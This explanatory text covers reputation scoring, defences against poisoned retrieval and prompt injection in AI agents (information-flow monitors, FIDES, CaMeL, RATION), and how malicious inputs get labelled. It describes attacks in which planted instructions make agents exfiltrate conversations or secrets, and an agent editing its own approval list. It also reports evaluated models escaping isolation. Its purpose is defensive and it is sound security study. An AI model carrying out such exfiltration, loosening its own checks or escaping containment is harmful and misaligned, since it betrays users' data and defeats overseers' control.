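Windows has a similar system called SmartScreen. It scores the publisher who signed a file and, separately, the file's hash. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for trust, but says a new file can need several weeks and hundreds of clean installs before SmartScreen stops showing warnings. A publisher's good record can carry over to new versions signed with the same identity, while an unsigned program starts from zero with each update. Apps from Microsoft's own store never trigger these warnings.

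Gmail scores senders partly by how recipients react. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines a sender's spam rate as the percentage of messages that recipients manually mark as spam. Suped, an email-software vendor, reports that Google tells bulk senders to stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. For a firm that sends 5,000 messages a day, 15 complaints would reach the upper limit, so a competitor could push it there with a few fake complaints. Suped adds that Google hasn't documented any automatic rejection at 0.3%.

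Senders must also authenticate their mail to prove who they are. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and now rejects some non-compliant mail, temporarily or permanently. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements hadn't changed. Google is also retiring the dashboards that showed senders the reputation of their domains and IP addresses, as announced in its *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface*. Gmail may still calculate these scores, but spammers will lose dashboards they could have used to test their methods.

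### Newcomers, stolen reputations and fake identities

Reputation systems put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Betterbird (2026), a small open-source email program, complained in January that Windows flags its new files as suspicious because they have no history. The project bought a signing certificate, but that doesn't bring instant trust. Extended Validation certificates, a more expensive type, no longer do so either, although Betterbird's blog post says they do. text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) explains that from about 2013 to 2019 any file signed with such a certificate started with a good reputation, so developers could in effect buy one. Microsoft has since ended this, and newcomers now have to wait for a good reputation whichever certificate they buy.

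A fairer approach is to start a new source at the average for new sources. If m of its n items so far were malicious, its estimated base rate is

(m + a) / (n + a + b)

where a and b are chosen so that a/(a + b) is the average among newcomers. With a = 1 and b = 19, a new source starts at 5%. After 100 harmless items it is at 0.8%, and after 1,000 at 0.1%. The detector from the earlier example makes the wait easier to bear. If a newcomer's item passes the check, its chance of being malicious falls from 5% to about 0.3%. The product can then often deliver the item with some restrictions and save outright blocking for items that fail.

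An attacker who takes over a trusted account or website inherits its reputation. If the base rate of malicious inputs from a source is 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1% of alarms about it are correct, so a product that relies on that rate will ignore a correct alarm after the takeover. One remedy is to cap trust by never assuming a rate below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 9% of alarms are correct, which may justify a closer look. Measuring the rate over a short time window also helps. Suppose a sender has sent 1,000 harmless messages a day for months, and on the day of the break-in 200 out of 1,000 are malicious. The malicious share is 20% over one day but only 0.2% over 90 days. Browsers no longer reported downloads from sites that CAMP trusted, so Google kept crawling those sites to analyse their files and stopped trusting any site where it found malware.

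Attackers can also create many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Fake identities can replace one another as each gets blocked, as the gang's 13,000 addresses did, or they can vouch for one another. The usual defence is to attach reputation to something that takes money or effort to obtain. Microsoft's signing service, for example, costs about $10 a month and requires proof of identity. At that price, 13,000 signing identities would have cost the gang $130,000 a month, and the gang would also have had to pass the identity checks. New identities should also score no better than those with slightly bad records, or attackers will discard an identity after its first offence.

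### Scoring the documents a language model reads

Many AI products answer questions by searching a collection of documents for the ones most similar to the question and passing them to a language model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, normally does not take into account who wrote the documents, so an attacker who can add documents to the collection can poison the answers.

The simplest remedy is to multiply each document's similarity score by a weight for its source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 120 health documents, 10 of which contained false medical claims. Peer-reviewed papers had a weight of 0.95 and AI-generated posts 0.30. Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of poisoned documents fell only from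 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 results. Poisoned documents with a false source label got through more easily. The test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that better search results don't guarantee better security.

Another way is to take a vote among the sources. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates each source's reliability and weights its vote accordingly. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a document's search ranking as a stand-in for reliability, because getting a page to the top of a search engine takes work. The method draws two of the 50 retrieved documents at random, favoring higher-ranked ones, and has the model answer from those two alone. After 20 such draws, it looks for the largest group of answers that do not contradict one another and gives the model the documents used to produce them.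 Shen, Imana and colleagues tested the method by replacing one of the 50 documents with a prompt injection and measuring GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a standard set of questions.

| Method | No attack | Top document poisoned | Last document poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.4% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| RobustRAG (an unweighted vote) | 63.4% | 60.6% | 63.0% |
| Weighted sampling | 68.6% | 60.8% | 68.6% |

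Both votes are far better than no defence, but weighting changes which positions are dangerous. With the weights Shen and colleagues used, the last document has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 samples, whereas the top one appears in about four. The weighted vote therefore loses nothing to an attack from the bottom of the list but loses 7.8 points to one from the top, compared with 2.8 for the unweighted vote. Weighting makes sense if attackers find the top ranks hard to reach.

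A defence of this kind also throws out honest documents, and researchers often fail to report how many. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences, including Shen and colleagues'. Twelve gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use, and a buyer needs that rate to work out from Bayes' rule how far to believe an alarm. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter and ran it on their own collections, it discarded 42% of the clean documents. That may matter little when ten documents give the same answer, but it could be serious when only one does. They also point out that scoring by source resists fake identities only as well as the system that issues the identities does, and that an attacker may prefer to ruin an honest source's score.

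Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a screen for incoming documents, a re-ranking by trust, and a vote among three language models from different companies. Together these cut the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copy of the question that the attack normally puts at the start of each document and gave the documents plausible titles. All 500 poisoned documents passed the screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. The vote failed because all three models read the same poisoned documents. In the paper's tests, agreement among the models reached 96% while the attack success rate was close to 99%.

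### When the trust weight is wrong

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, shows how hard it is to set the weight, using a product from the author's own company. The product stores an AI agent's memories and scores each one by adding its similarity to the question and the trust in the channel that it came through:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

Memories from untrusted channels such as web pages get a trust score of 0, and those from the user's own conversations get 0.7. Karunanidhi added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the total, all worded like ordinary conversation. One gave the wrong number of Spotify playlists. The product's content filter had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test, but it let through all 360 because the only thing wrong with the text was that it was false.

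A false memory beats a true one if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the weights the product shipped with (w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60), this limit is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32. Changing the weights to w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45 raises the limit to 0.544. The table shows the share of 120 questions that the system answered correctly.

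| Contents of the memory | Trust ignored | w_t = 0.15 | w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |
| False memories added | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories, plus many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers came through an untrusted channel | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The lower weight had almost no effect. The higher one worked by excluding all untrusted memories, even when they held the only correct answer. The 70% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted memories never contained an answer, so excluding them only removed irrelevant material. An attacker who got a genuine source labelled untrusted could make its contents impossible to find.

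The problem comes from adding similarity and trust together. Similarity measures how relevant a memory is, while trust concerns whether it is likely to be harmful, so an attacker can make up for low trust with extra relevance. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much retrieved material may come from untrusted channels, so that it can never fill the results or vanish from them. The idea sounds sensible but is untested.

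Trust labels also have to stay accurate when text is processed. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck on how attackers disguise the origin of a text. For example, an agent may summarise an untrusted web page and save the summary as its own note, which then counts as trusted. To prevent this, the product can record the origin when the text first arrives and give anything derived from it the lowest trust level among its sources. The product can then also use these labels to help decide which actions an agent may take.

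### Checking links before an agent opens them

Opening a link can cause harm because the request sends information out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which planted instructions made the app load an invisible image. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so loading the image sent the text to the attacker. In another case, the coding agent Claude Code could run the network command ping without asking for approval. Planted instructions made it put secrets into the name of the site to contact, and looking up that name sent them to the attacker.

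A link check therefore has to come before the lookup, which favours a list stored on the device, like the one in CAMP's first step. It also has to cover the whole address, because the part after the site's name can carry private data. Checking matters more for agents than for people because agents can open many more pages. At the 0.35% rate for search results, an agent that visits 200 randomly chosen domains has about a 50% chance of reaching at least one malicious domain. A check that caught 70% of malicious domains, the share of malware that CAMP caught, would cut that to about 19%. These domains may be dangerous to people without containing anything aimed at an agent.

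A trustworthy site can also carry text that shouldn't be trusted. A browser can tell where each script on a page comes from, because scripts usually load from explicit addresses, but an agent reads the article, advertisements and comments as one stream. If a product scores only the site, a comment posted a minute ago gets the same score as the article above it. The product should score the comments separately where the page's structure allows it, or trust the whole page no more than its least trustworthy part.

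### What a signature proves

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashes, digital signatures and certificates among the ways to check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. Signatures are still useful to a scoring system because they give it a stable identity to link a history to. In CAMP's data, most requests for malware involved unsigned files, so a trusted signature was a good sign.

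*Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a less obvious gap in products that deliver documents in signed packs with precomputed vectors, the lists of numbers a search system uses to judge what each text is about. The signature covers both the text and the vectors but doesn't show that they match. A publisher could attach vectors that make a text come up for unrelated questions, and the signature would still be valid. Recomputing the vectors from the text on arrival would close this gap but take some extra computing time.

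Research on provenance lags behind research on attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 64 papers mainly about attacks but only four whose main defence was to protect the document collection or trace failures back to it. A later paper, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), tested defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. The most effective was a list of the hashes of approved documents, which blocked every poisoned passage that came directly from an unlisted document. Some attacks still worked because the filter did not cover the descriptions in a map of people, things and relationships that the system had built from its documents.

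The list also can't distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine one that nobody has registered yet, and in this field users need the newest amendments most. Leaving out an unregistered amendment appeared harmless in the test only because its wording still reached the model through the map in 14 of 16 cases. If the filter had also covered the map, those answers would probably have been out of date. Someone has to confirm each new amendment with the regulator that issued it, much as a clerk confirms a supplier's new bank details by calling the number already on file.

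## Limiting what the product does when the model is fooled

Even if a product scores its inputs carefully, some malicious ones will reach the model and fool it. The harm then depends on what the product lets the model do. For example, the $0.50 price floor on OpenAI's vending agent held even after the attacker had fooled the agent.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* turns this kind of limit into a general design. An operating system does not trust the programs it runs, so Android blocks a game that tries to read another app's private files. The paper proposes treating an agent's model the same way, so that the model may request any action but other software decides whether to allow it.

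### A monitor outside the model

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that allows or blocks each action the model requests. It applies a policy, which is a set of rules from the user, an administrator or the developer. Nothing the agent reads may loosen these rules. The monitor works the same way whether a bad request comes from a prompt injection, a mistake or a flaw in the model's training.

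A monitor is only useful if it checks every request, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. This is hard when the agent has a command line. If the monitor checks only the email tool, the agent can send a file with a network command instead. The model must also be unable to change the monitor or its rules, a property called tamper resistance.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions that its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises mail needs permission to read the inbox but not to delete anything. Least privilege doesn't help when a task needs a dangerous combination of permissions. An agent that reads private mail and sends messages can leak the mail while using only tools it is supposed to have.

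Information-flow control can block a harmful combination of actions that are each allowed on their own. It labels data, and the labels carry over to any text derived from that data, like the trust labels on an agent's memories. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the system then looks for flows of labelled data that break the rules. For example, a rule can let an agent read a salary list and send email, but not email the salary list.

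### One email task, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. An outside attacker has sent an email with an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to them.

Each piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a text has several sources, only people who may read every source may read the text. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document, and Bob, Cem and Dina another, then only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both.

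Suppose the policy says that the agent may send email only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. A simple agent with labels would work like this:

1. The user's request is trusted, so the agent starts with full permissions.
2. The agent reads the emails. The outsider's message is untrusted, and nobody can tell which parts of its input a model relied on, so everything the model writes from now on counts as untrusted.
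3. The fooled model asks to forward the top message to the attacker. The monitor blocks the request.
4. The model asks to send the summary to the manager. The monitor blocks this too, because the request carries the same label.

The attack fails, but the agent also fails to complete the task. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES to avoid this problem. It adapts the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models.

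1. The planning model sees the user's request and asks for the emails.
2. The product stores the emails and gives the planning model only a name for them, such as #emails.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise #emails. This model reads the injected instruction, but all it can do is write text. The product stores the text as #summary and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to send #summary to the manager. Untrusted text had no influence on the choice of action or recipient, so the monitor allows the request, and the product fills in the text.

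The attacker can still corrupt the summary. The outsider's email might get the second model to write that the project is on schedule, and the manager would then receive a false report from a trusted colleague.

The planning model sometimes needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may allow this because the untrusted text then controls only one bit. But ten such answers can steer the agent among as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action, and the designer has to be comfortable with all of them.

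The reader labels also protect data only when the agent copies it into a request. Suppose an agent opens one website if a secret sales figure is high and another if it is low. Anyone who can watch both sites learns something about the figure. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would require blocking almost every outward action after the agent has read a secret.

The security of FIDES comes from its policy checks. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions. With suitable policies it stopped every attack, but without the checks practical attacks got through. Hiding the emails keeps the agent useful under those checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

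The monitor's rules can also be less strict. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets an agent send data if no untrusted text influenced the decision or if every recipient may read the data. A user can then have the agent send a private document to an outsider, but an injected instruction cannot make it do so.

Labels tend to accumulate, which makes them less useful. When a model combines ten sources, it is safest to assume that its output carries all their labels, and after a few steps almost everything is labeled both secret and untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each source influenced the output, but says that tracking labels through a language model remains unsolved.

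### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven published attacks on AI products to show that these principles matter in practice. It lists the principles each attack violated, usually more than one. The paper's summary table and its descriptions of the attacks differ slightly, so the counts below are given separately for the table and the descriptions.

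| Principle | Attacks in the summary table | Attacks in the descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | 11 | 11 | OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, copied a user's personal details from a logged-in site into an attacker's web page |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 | The coding agent Devin could open any network port to the public, and an injection used this to expose all its files |
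| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 | An encoded script in an uploaded file got past DeepSeek's filtering and stole the key to a user's account |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings and add commands to the list that runs without approval |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | 1 | A web page got an agent to copy a malicious command and paste it into a terminal, a trick long used on people |

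The differences come from three attacks. The description adds least privilege for the theft of ChatGPT conversations through its memory feature. It adds complete mediation and tamper resistance for an attack on the code editor Cursor through a malicious support ticket. It leaves out human error for the attack on Operator.

The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is unsurprising, because untrusted text by definition influences what the agent does in a prompt injection, so nearly any successful attack will count. The result for least privilege is more informative, because it means that narrower permissions would have prevented or limited more than half of the attacks. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven come from the blog *Embrace the Red*, which is among the paper's listed affiliations, and they appear to be demonstrations by researchers rather than criminal thefts.

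Narrower permissions are harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary app. A developer can list the permissions an app needs before anyone installs it because the app's job is fixed, whereas an agent's job changes with every request. Devin's port tool could have a list of safe ports, but the right list may depend on the task. A language model could write the rules for each task, but then the monitor would depend on another model that makes mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for software that translates instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" into exact rules and checks the translation. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, partly because "sensitive" has no exact meaning.

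### Will better models make the monitor unnecessary?

Recent figures only partly support the objection that robust models make these limits unnecessary. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models without any defence. Injections succeeded in 62.5% of AgentDojo's test cases against the older GPT-4.1, but in only 0.2% against GPT-5.4. On DTap, a newer set of tasks in which an automated attacker writes the injections, 38.7% succeeded against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 has evidently become good at ignoring AgentDojo's well-known style of attack.

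*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons to enforce rules with a monitor instead of relying on the model. The first is that a model may behave differently from one run to the next or after a small change to its input, whereas a monitor applies the same rule every time. This is a strong argument for rules such as a spending cap. The second is that natural language is ambiguous. A request to share a report with "the team" leaves unclear whether that includes a contractor, which an explicit policy would specify. This argument is weaker because someone still has to write the policy, and the paper acknowledges that getting a policy to match what people want is an open problem.

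The opposite objection is that capable models will break out of whatever contains them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show gaps in particular systems and do not prove that containment is impossible. It also argues that rules are easier to improve than models. People can read a rule and check whether the monitor enforces it, and if they shorten the list of permitted actions, everything already forbidden stays forbidden. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one weakness and introduce another.

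But the argument about shorter lists assumes that the monitor works as intended, and the objection is that a capable model will find where it fails. The paper concedes that this is difficult to rule out when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Its reply is therefore most convincing for a small monitor with few functions, which engineers can check thoroughly.

### CaMeL: fix the plan first

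CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) strictly separates the plan from the data. A model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text. An interpreter then runs the program and checks each step against information-flow rules. In the email task, the program would fetch the emails, summarise them and send the result to the manager. An injected instruction might change the summary but could not add a step.

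Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL reduced attack success on AgentDojo to nearly zero while remaining useful. They doubt that this would hold for realistic tasks, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A design that failed all six would lose only 6.2 points.

AgentDyn, a new benchmark, has 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and all of them require replanning. They also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail them. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed none of the tasks, with or without attacks, which is the same result as an agent that does nothing.

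These tests may not show CaMeL at its best, because other teams ran them. The benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. However, Du and colleagues ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, and it completed 42.5% of the tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 86.0% for the undefended agent. The six replanning tasks can explain only a small part of that gap. The rest probably comes from faulty programs or from rules that blocked legitimate steps.

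### Letting the plan change

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that a general-purpose agent must be able to revise both its plan and its policy. Suppose a user asks for last week's sales from a billing service, and the service replies that the address the agent called no longer exists and gives a new one. An agent with a fixed plan would keep calling the old address. Adding branches to the plan helps with a few foreseeable errors, but nobody can list every error in advance, and an attacker may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

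Fixed policies can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. CaMeL's rule for payments in AgentDojo is roughly that the recipient must come from the user and must be allowed to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain email, the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. But if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, an injection can raise the amount. The rule allows that payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

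Once plans and policies can change, the attacker will try to change them. Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model judge each proposed change without seeing the raw web page or email. The model would see only a structured summary, such as the old step, the new step and the reason for the change. A model could also write a small program that checks incoming data. If the system is looking up a company's revenue, the program might accept only a number from the revenue cell of the right table and ignore all other text on the page. The system would ask the user when the user's wishes are unclear.

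This leaves an attacker some room, though much less than a free-form page does. A summary containing "use the new address" looks the same whether the address is genuine or hostile, and a false number in the right cell passes the check. Xiang and colleagues present no experiments, so the error rate of such a judge is unknown. They aim to make crude attacks fail and skilled ones difficult while keeping the agent useful, and they don't claim perfect security.

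### RATION: cap what adds up

RATION, which researchers at Perplexity and two universities released in October 2026, lets the agent change its plan and limits the total risk of what it does. Du and colleagues give the example of an injection that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

Before each task, a model reads the user's request and extracts any explicit limits, such as the permitted recipient of an email or the maximum size of a payment. The model reads only the request, so an injection in a web page cannot influence it. It also assigns the task to a category, such as report delivery. Earlier runs in that category determine which tools the agent may use, how many tool calls it may make, how many of those calls may change something or contact someone, and how much text it may process.

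During the task, an ordinary program checks every call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not on the list. If a call exceeds one of the three limits from earlier runs, the program holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack. Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools at the start and never adds to them, Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works, and DRIFT checks departures from an initial plan.

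| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% (86.0%) | 53.7% (68.3%) | 38.7% (80.7%) |
| Tool Filter | 3.4% (34.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 11.2% (29.0%) |
| CaMeL | 0.2% (42.5%) | 0.2% (0.0%) | 28.4% (68.7%) |
| Progent | 7.1% (80.9%) | 2.2% (6.7%) | 31.1% (77.1%) |
| DRIFT | 9.2% (73.1%) | 5.4% (36.7%) | 29.2% (67.5%) |
| RATION | 0.0% (83.6%) | 1.4% (63.3%) | 16.5% (80.4%) |

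On a fourth benchmark, RATION cut attack success from 46.8% to zero. The drop in completed tasks is small on every benchmark, and the 5-point drop on AgentDyn amounts to three tasks out of 60. The choice of benchmark matters a lot, because Progent looks excellent on AgentDojo and nearly useless on AgentDyn.

The DTap column is the best guide to current products because it uses GPT-5.4 and varied attacks. The other results come from GPT-4.1, which Du and colleagues chose because GPT-5.4 resists those benchmarks' attacks so well that there would be little to measure. On DTap, about one attack in six still succeeds against RATION. On DTap's telecom tasks, attackers who adapted to the defence raised their success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%.

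Whether a defence is worth the loss of usefulness depends on how common attacks are, as with the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 and a successful attack costs $1,000. On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowers the task completion rate by 43.5 percentage points and the attack success rate by 62.3 points, so it is worth using if more than about 1 task in 1,400 is attacked. For RATION the threshold is about 1 in 26,000. If only 0.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence, one that lost as many tasks as CaMeL would be worth using only if more than a fifth of all tasks were attacked.

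### The price of a 95th-percentile limit

RATION sets each of its three limits at the 95th percentile of earlier runs, so about 5% of ordinary runs will exceed each limit. The share of runs interrupted would be 5% if the same runs exceed all three limits, about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if the limits are independent, and 15% if no run exceeds more than one. The true share is probably towards the lower end of this range, because a run with many tool calls usually also processes a lot of text.

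Of every 1,000 ordinary runs, 50 to 150 hit at least one limit. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, nearly all interruptions are false alarms, which is a good reason to pause the agent at these limits rather than stop it.

Runs in new categories are more likely to hit a limit. When a category has fewer than 20 earlier runs, RATION sets each limit at the highest value seen so far. If the next run is similar to the n earlier ones, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding a given limit. After nine runs that chance is 10% for each limit, so 10% to 30% of runs would exceed at least one.

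The pause gives limited protection because the model that reconsiders is the one the injection fooled. If the model continues, the limit rises by half at each pause, so a limit of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, and about 114 after six pauses.

Du and colleagues also added RATION's parts one after another to see what each contributes. On AgentDyn, the limits taken from the user's request cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and adding the list of tools cut it to 5.9%. Adding the three limits from earlier runs cut it to 1.4% but also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, these three limits stopped no further attacks. Most of the protection therefore comes from the user's request, and a vague request provides much less. *AutoDojo* classifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 requests as fully specified. Another 30 leave some detail open, and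 12 leave open what the agent should do.

In the forged invoice example, a clerk asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, and the bill contains a fraudster's account number. The clerk names no recipient, so RATION has no explicit limit to apply. It would allow the payment, which uses an expected tool, takes one call and looks like any other. CaMeL's rule would block it, along with every genuine bill that arrives by email. A better rule would compare the account with the one the firm last used for that supplier and hold the payment if they differ.

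The limits also depend on the earlier runs used to set them. Du and colleagues generated these runs without attacks, so they knew that all of them were harmless. A company would take the runs from its own logs, which may include unnoticed attacks. Each attack could raise a limit or add a tool to the list, so someone has to work out which past runs were malicious.

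## Getting malicious inputs labelled by users, crowds and experts

A company needs labels to know which of its past agent runs, emails or downloads were malicious. A label is a recorded judgement that an item is malicious or harmless. Filters are trained on labels, and a source's trust score is largely a count of them. Labels for malicious items are scarce because the items are rare. If 1 item in 10,000 is malicious, an analyst reading at random would have to read about 10,000 items to find each malicious one. Attackers also make malicious items look harmless, so even people who study an item may disagree about its label.

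The labels also come late. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of this delay in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, using 1.1 million programs that people submitted between 2012 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through dozens of antivirus products. Among programs scanned more than once, 29.6% had at least five more detections in the last scan than in the first, and only 0.25% had at least five fewer. A filter that trains on a new program in its first week will therefore often learn to treat malware as harmless.

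Miller and colleagues retrained a detector every week, tested it on the following week's files, and varied how soon it received the correct labels.

| When correct labels reach the detector | Malware caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Only when someone happens to resubmit the file | 76% |
| Four weeks after the file first appears | 80% |
| One week after | 84% |
| At once | 92% |

"Correct" here means matching the verdict of the antivirus products at least eight months later. Four detections were enough to count as malware. The two middle rows are upper limits because some malware goes unnoticed for more than a month.

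### Where labels come from

| Source | Speed | Cost | Usual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and employees who report | Minutes | Low, but someone has to sort the reports | Reporting spam and honest mail |
| Volunteers who vote | Hours | Free, but volunteers have limited time | Taking an unfamiliar bank for a fake |
| Paid staff and experts | Seconds for a plain phishing page, hours or days for malware | High | Fatigue, and different ideas of what counts |
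| Pooled antivirus verdicts | A first answer at once, a settled one much later | Access limits and fees | Missing new malware and flagging scrambled honest software |
| AI models | Seconds | A small fraction of wages | Flagging text that only discusses attacks |
| Attack contests | Weeks, then thousands of labels together | Prizes | Collecting attacks that suit the contest's rules |

### Employees who report phishing

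In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested the fastest of these sources at a company with more than 56,000 staff. The company gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Over 15 months it also sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees, so the researchers knew when each one arrived and who reported it.

About 10% of the reports came within five minutes and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and that one report would very probably come within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is a little optimistic, because if each report has a 10% chance of coming that fast, the chance of getting at least one is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. The chance of getting at least one within half an hour is 94% or more. The employees also didn't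 tire of reporting, and those who were thanked for a correct report went on to report more.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. These figures seem to include reports of the simulated emails. Of the 7,191 reports about real mail, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or newsletters, which leaves at most 18% for phishing and malware. A filter trained directly on such reports would learn to block a lot of legitimate mail.

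The company avoided this by running every report through a second automatic scanner. People decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the scanner in 50 of them. The company also judged employees' accuracy against the scanner's verdicts, as corrected by the IT department, so an attack that fooled the scanner could count as an employee's mistake. Reports were most useful when staff searched for similar messages. In the last five months, 918 reports of real phishing led staff to 252 campaigns with 28,830 emails, or about 31 labelled emails per correct report.

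### Volunteers who vote

Anyone can submit a suspicious web address to PhishTank, a public website, and vote on other people's submissions. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied 200,908 addresses and 881,511 votes from 2007. Confirming an address took 46 hours on average, with a median of 15 hours, and 12% of the sites went offline before the vote finished.

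One study compared PhishTank with the private list of a company that pays staff to check addresses. On average, PhishTank received an ordinary phishing address 11 minutes earlier than the company did, but confirmed it 16 hours later. The company needed about 8 seconds to confirm an address, probably because the employee who entered it usually also approved it. Over four weeks, the two lists together held 11,315 ordinary phishing addresses, of which PhishTank had 73% and the company 77%.

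PhishTank's decisions were mostly right. Moore and Clayton found 42 that it later reversed, including 39 that had wrongly labelled legitimate sites, such as eBay's, as phishing. The true number of errors may be higher, since they could count only those that someone had disputed. In 12 of the 42 cases, the first vote had been unanimous. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. Twenty-five moderators cast 74% of all votes.

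Much of the volunteers' effort was wasted. One gang generated a separate address for nearly every email it sent, and addresses on its 3,260 domains made up 60% of all submissions. Volunteers cast 550,851 votes on these addresses, about 169 per domain. If PhishTank had grouped addresses by domain before asking for votes, most of those votes could have gone to sites that nobody had judged yet.

### Pooled antivirus verdicts

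The usual shortcut for labelling files is to count how many antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag them, but this count changes from day to day. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had 65 engines rescan 14,423 new files every day for over a year. They recorded 2.6 million changes of verdict, 68% of which were part of a reversal in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back a day later.

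If one flag were enough to call a file malware, 41.6% of the files would have been labelled both malicious and benign during the year. With a threshold of two flags, only 3.1% would have been. Yet 50 of the 93 research papers that explained their method used a threshold of one. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to filter out brief label changes.

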